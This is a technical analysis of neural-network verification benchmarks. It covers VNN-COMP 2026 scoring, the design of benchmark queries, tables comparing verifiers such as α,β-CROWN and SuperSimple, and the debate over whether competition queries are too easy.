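Researchers usually estimate the benefit of combining verifiers by imagining a perfect selector that picks the fastest one for every query. No real program achieves this, because it would have to know the fastest verifier in advance. A simpler option is to divide the available time among several verifiers. This loses little if the verifiers stop making progress early, as α,β-CROWN does on the hard digit classifiers.

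### What VNN-COMP scores show

VNN-COMP is the largest regular comparison of verifiers on common queries. Under the scoring that Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for an undecided query, and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. One wrong answer therefore cancels 15 correct ones, which discourages guessing to gain precision. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up the rescaled scores.

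A tool that proves a property in one second gets the same score as a tool that needs 99 of the 100 seconds allowed. The score therefore reflects only how many queries a tool settles within the time limit. It can't show that a method that uses little compute does nearly as well in a tenth of the time, or that a more precise method would overtake it with a longer limit.

The people who propose a benchmark set its time limits, which normally may total no more than six hours. In the regular track of 2026, the limits averaged 141 seconds per query. On CNN-B-Adv, Hybrid MILP takes about half an hour for an image that α,β-CROWN leaves undecided, so it would get no points for such an image under a typical limit. The organisers adjust the limits for start-up time, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, so that slow-starting tools aren't at a disadvantage on short queries.

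Rescaling gives every benchmark the same weight. If the best tool settles every query, each query is worth 8.3 points on one benchmark with 12 queries and 0.09 points on another with 1,080. Ranking tools by score can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the number of queries settled. Bright, a branch-and-bound verifier, settled 2,048 queries and scored 1,000.5 points. NNV settled 57 fewer but scored 149 points more, because it had results on 19 benchmarks and Bright on only 11. Rescaling also makes scores from different years hard to compare, since the best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points whether it settles all the queries or a tenth of them.

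The competition compares whole programs, with settings chosen by their developers. This helps someone choose a program, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a relaxation or a rule for selecting neurons. It also shows little about how well programs complement each other, because α,β-CROWN settled all but 209 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track, so another program could add at most those 209.

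Besides the scores, the organisers publish curves showing how many queries each tool settled over time, and they put each tool's result files online. These files list results for individual queries, so anyone can run paired tests, count the queries that only one tool settled, and use the recorded times to recompute the ranking for a shorter time limit.

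## Benchmarks that can show whether a middle setting helps

Comparing precision settings is informative only on queries where they give different answers. A benchmark for middle settings therefore needs queries that attacks don't refute and fast bounds don't prove, but that some method can settle.

In the four-neuron example, the property $f<c$ is false for every threshold $c$ up to 2, and fast bounds with the best slopes prove it for every $c$ above 3.5, so only thresholds between 2 and 3.5 can separate the methods. If thresholds were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 5, about 70% of the queries would fall outside this range.

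### Choosing the radius

A robustness query has no threshold to adjust, so the benchmark can vary the radius instead. Suppose the inputs of the four-neuron network lie in $[-r,r]$ and the property is $f<2.8$. The network has no bias terms, so all its bounds are proportional to $r$. The true maximum is $2r$ and the best triangle bound is $3.5r$.

| Radius | What settles the query |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Fast bounds with the best slopes |
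| 0.8 to 0.93 | Treating $a_3$ exactly |
| 0.93 to 1.12 | Joining $a_1$ and $a_2$ |
| 1.12 to 1.4 | Recovering both dependencies |
| 1.4 and above | An attack |

On a real network, the useful range of radii for each image runs from the largest radius that fast bounds can prove to the smallest at which an attack succeeds. Bisection finds both ends, and ten halvings narrow each to about a thousandth of the starting interval. The benchmark can then use one or more radii in between.

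A single radius for all images is simpler, but it can hide large differences between verifiers. On the 6×500 digit classifier, for example, partial MILP proved one image robust at more than twice the radius that α,β-CROWN could, but both methods can prove it at the usual radius. If the radius is chosen per image, however, the results only compare verifiers and no longer describe how robust the network is at a radius someone cares about.

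### Filtering the queries

After choosing the radius, the benchmark's designer runs the attack and the fast bounds and discards most of the queries they settle. The α,β-CROWN team did this for ViT, a benchmark of two small vision transformers. According to the team's description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, they removed every image on which PGD succeeded with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps and every image that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. They kept 100 images per network, and no tool in VNN-COMP 2026 found a counterexample for any of them.

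Screening a benchmark with a weak attack can leave false properties in it. In ML4ACOPF, a power-grid benchmark, the perturbation size and the permitted violation were adjusted until a simple version of PGD found no counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN still found them for 6 of the 69 queries.

Removing every false property from a benchmark lets false proofs go unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On CIFAR-100, however, ACT proved only 35 properties to α,β-CROWN's 127, and it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Given this record and Marabou's unsound results on vision transformers in 2023, ACT's 200 proofs need an independent check before anyone treats them as progress. False proofs are easier to catch on CIFAR-100 because its designers deliberately kept about 18% of queries with counterexamples.

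Designers should also drop queries whose answer depends on rounding. On a 2026 benchmark of 50 queries about cruise control, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, while two other tools each got credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one query must have counted as both proved and refuted, presumably because its counterexample was valid only within the organisers' output tolerance.

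The benchmark should keep queries that no verifier can settle yet, but in a separate group. Without them, it could not show that a new method settles queries no existing method can.

### Separate tuning sets and long enough limits

A benchmark also needs separate queries for tuning. In the 2025 competition, participants had to fix their parameters before the organisers published the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). New images alone may not be enough, because the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have been in use since 2022 and developers have had years to tune their tools to them. A stricter test would also hold back some networks.

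The time limit must be long enough for the slower method to finish, which restricts how many queries a benchmark can contain. Suppose a middle method settles every query that the baseline settles, plus another tenth of the benchmark's queries. A paired test needs at least six of these additional queries to bring the probability of a chance result below 5%, so the benchmark needs about 60 queries. Hybrid MILP needs half an hour for a hard CNN-B-Adv image, so 60 queries could take 30 hours, five times what VNN-COMP normally allows per benchmark.

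### What fast methods settled in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,618 queries in 30 benchmarks. One entry, SuperSimple, runs only PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN, so its results can be used to estimate how many of those queries can separate precise methods from fast ones. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, entered it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to show differences between modern verifiers.

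The table shows how many properties each tool proved in the regular track. It leaves out counterexamples, except in the last column, which gives all queries that α,β-CROWN didn't settle correctly. The time limits are averages calculated from each benchmark's rounded total.

| Benchmark | Queries | Limit | SuperSimple | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Vibecheck | α,β-CROWN | Not settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
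| MalBeWare (malware) | 150 | 100 s | 120 | 120 | 118 | 121 | 121 | 0 |
| CORA (small images) | 180 | 30 s | 21 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 28 |
| Dist-Shift (sheared digits) | 72 | 300 s | 53 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 150 s | 11 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| SAT ReLU (logic) | 100 | 100 s | 31 | 50 | 39 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 54 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 0 |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 1,080 | 20 s | 161 | 390 | 387 | 418 | 418 | 0 |
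| Relusplitter | 120 | 180 s | 28 | 84 | 70 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| ML4ACOPF (power grids) | 69 | 600 s | 17 | 45 | 34 | 60 | 62 | 1 |
| LinearizeNN (taxiing aircraft) | 60 | 900 s | 14 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 194 | 110 s | 26 | 121 | 163 | 184 | 194 | 0 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 300 s | 8 | 64 | 50 | 64 | 66 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 0 | 104 | 88 | 125 | 127 | 40 |
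| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 s | 0 | 100 | 75 | 139 | 139 | 23 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 360 s | 0 | 16 | 6 | 22 | 27 | 22 |
| Cersyve (safety certificates) | 12 | 90 s | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ViT | 200 | 100 s | – | 63 | 70 | 111 | 123 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 s | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 21 | 1,030 s | – | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| MetaRoom (camera motion) | 100 | 210 s | – | 92 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 1 |
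| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 62 | 350 s | – | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 80 | 27 s | – | – | 0 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | 600 s | – | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 1,200 s | – | 15 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 0 |

SuperSimple has results for 16 benchmarks (the competition's summary gives 17). On these 16, it found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 34% as many proofs (544 against 1,607). So α,β-CROWN proved at least 1,063 properties that the fast methods, as SuperSimple ran them, did not. About a quarter of these are in SafeNLP, which contributes almost a third of the track's queries.

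On MalBeWare, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 queries and came second, so the benchmark leaves little room for improvement. On CORA, SuperSimple settled 147 queries and the best tools settled 152, while α,β-CROWN couldn't settle 28. Some of CORA's queries are therefore too easy to separate the tools, and others may be too hard.

The zeros are less reliable evidence, because SuperSimple may have run out of time. It ran on a machine without a GPU, and the CIFAR-100 networks have at least 17 convolutional layers. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes the queries that plain CROWN proves, but α-CROWN should still prove some of the rest. α,β-CROWN proved at least a dozen of them in under three seconds on a GPU.

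SuperSimple's absence from eight benchmarks is even weaker evidence about fast bounds. The organisers leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every query. On Collins RUL, α,β-CROWN needed about a second or less for most queries, and SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples by sampling and optimisation, so SuperSimple probably failed to run properly there.

On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple completed 54 proofs, 14 in about 6.5 seconds each and 40 in about 9.6 seconds each. Since it tries CROWN before α-CROWN, the slower 40 probably needed optimised slopes. If so, this small step up in precision almost quadrupled the number of proofs while adding about three seconds per query.

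### Benchmarks designed to be difficult

The proposers of Relusplitter, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, consider many existing benchmarks too easy or too hard to evaluate modern verifiers. Their program takes a network and a property from an older benchmark and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. For example, suppose a neuron's input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is then always on, and its output $z$ can be rewritten as

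$$z=2+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-z).$$

Both new neurons are unstable. At $z=2$ their true outputs are 0, but the triangles allow the first to be $\frac12$ while the second stays at 0, so the upper bound on this expression rises from 2 to 2.5.

Because the function doesn't change, the answer to the original query is also the answer to the new one. In the 2026 version, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries, while SuperSimple settled 52. The benchmark can therefore distinguish fast methods from strong ones, but no longer the two strongest from each other. Networks rewritten as in the example would also favour some middle methods, because a joint constraint on the two new neurons removes all the added error.

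SAT ReLU, the logic benchmark on which rounding probably caused false proofs, also has known answers. Edoardo Manino built it from 50 formulas that can be satisfied and 50 that can't, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. He turned each formula into a network with one hidden layer, for which a counterexample exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Four tools settled all 100 queries. SuperSimple proved 31 of the 50 true properties, but all 14 of its incorrect answers were on this benchmark. SAT ReLU is useful for finding bugs, but success on it is weak evidence that a tool will work well on trained networks.

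The Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses six trained image classifiers. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per query. For each classifier, he selected two queries that took less than 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of these 60 queries, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. Twenty-one queries were not settled by any tool.

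The results seem to list each classifier's queries in order of difficulty. If they do, three of the 18 queries that had timed out at 1,000 seconds were false, because Vibecheck found a counterexample to each in under nine seconds. A timeout therefore doesn't show that a query needs tighter bounds, and a benchmark designer should try several attacks before assuming that it does.

### How training changes the answer

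In the older tests by Salman and colleagues, a middle method could add almost nothing on networks built with certified training, which minimises a provable bound on the worst-case error. Networks from newer certified training leave more for a middle method to prove. Kaulen trained his six classifiers with MTL-IBP, which combines a loss on adversarial examples with one based on interval bounds. The next table compares his four CIFAR-10 classifiers with two networks that Liao and colleagues tested. All results come from α,β-CROWN, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds for Kaulen's networks and 2,000 seconds for the others.

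| Network | Training | Radius | Accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Certified, older method | 8/255 | 29% | 25% | 0% |
| CNN-7 | MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide CNN-7 | MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| CNN-7 | MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CNN-B-Adv | Adversarial examples | 2/255 | 78% | 42% | 20% |

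Liao and colleagues used only 100 images per network, so their figures are less precise. At radius 8/255, MTL-IBP nearly doubles the ResNet's accuracy and leaves hardly any images undecided, but its accuracy of 57% is still low. Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

At radius 2/255, the certified networks are more accurate than CNN-B-Adv and easier to verify, so certified training doesn't always produce a less accurate network than adversarial training. But among the certified CIFAR-10 networks, these have the most undecided images. On the wide network, α,β-CROWN timed out on 1,433 of 10,000 images.

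Because of these timeouts, the results do not show whether the ordinary or the wide CNN-7 is more robust at 2/255. The true share of robust images lies between the share proved robust and the share not refuted, which is 66.0% to 72.6% for the ordinary network and 60.3% to 74.6% for the wide one. The ordinary network has the higher proved share, but the wide one could be more robust. A more precise method could settle this.

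Among verification-agnostic networks, the size of the input region also matters. VGGNet16, a standard image classifier with 138 million parameters, is by far the largest network in its class, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the benchmark's properties, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The networks in the ViT benchmark are much smaller and were trained mainly on adversarial examples, but every pixel can change, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries undecided.

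Each of these comparisons changes something besides the training. CORA could provide a cleaner test because its nine networks all have the same architecture, seven layers of 250 neurons. For each of three datasets, it includes one network from each of three kinds of training: ordinary training, training on interval bounds, and training on sets of inputs. The published totals combine all nine networks, but the result files list every query, so anyone could separate the results by network.

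### Are the competition's queries too easy?

Liao and colleagues complain that VNN-COMP has focused for five years on rather easy queries, which verifiers can settle within tens of seconds. They say that the typical time limit is 300 seconds and that developers have mainly optimised their tools for such queries.

In 2026, eight of the 24 regular benchmarks have an average time limit of more than 300 seconds per query, and VGGNet16 has a limit of 1,200. But these eight contain only 367 of the 3,373 queries, and at least half of all queries have a limit of about 100 seconds or less.

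A long time limit also doesn't make a benchmark hard. LinearizeNN allows 900 seconds, and nine tools settled every query. On ACAS Xu, where the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, α,β-CROWN now needs less than three seconds for most queries.

The complaint is most convincing for the open queries. Of the 209 that α,β-CROWN failed to settle in the regular track, 168 are in ViT, CIFAR-100, CORA and TinyImageNet, where the time limit is 100 seconds or less. The benchmarks with the longest limits are mostly ones whose queries the best tools can already settle. Challenging Certified Training is the main exception, with 22 open queries and an average limit of 360 seconds.

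One can also read the same results as evidence that separate middle methods are unnecessary. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the competition's queries, counting the extended track, where it settled all 245. It already contains several middle methods, such as optimised slopes and cuts. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which they say more than halved the running time when verifying the stability of neural controllers. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties on LSNC-ReLU, the 2026 benchmark for that task. On this view, a new relaxation is most useful as a component of branch-and-bound.

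The ranking also supports this view. α,β-CROWN won in both years, against six other ranked tools in 2025 and twelve in 2026. But the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and the 2025 competition had no entry like SuperSimple, so we can't tell from these two years whether the share of queries that fast methods can't solve has changed. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

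The opposing view is that the competition's selection of queries hides the need for other methods. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and participants have little reason to vote for one that their tools can't handle. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, including their time limits. This doesn't mean that anyone chose queries unfairly, and three of the team's benchmarks (ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) have many open queries. But their 100-second limit leaves slower methods no time to settle them.

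The scoring also hides possible time savings, because faster answers earn no extra points. On the smaller CIFAR-100 network, many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took almost exactly 19 seconds, while PyRAT took five to ten seconds on several of the same queries. The uniform times suggest that α,β-CROWN ran a fixed stage that was unnecessary for these queries. PyRAT proved fewer properties overall, but trying a faster setting first would have saved time.

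Running a middle method on the open queries with a longer time limit would help decide between the two views. The 28 open CORA queries are a good place to start. The CORA networks have 1,750 ReLUs each, close to the 1,600 of the 8×200 digit classifier, on which partial MILP took about two minutes per undecided image and proved most of those images robust. At that speed, all 28 queries would take about an hour. The ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet queries are less suitable because partial MILP can't yet handle the transformers in ViT, and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks are much deeper than any on which Liao and colleagues tested it.
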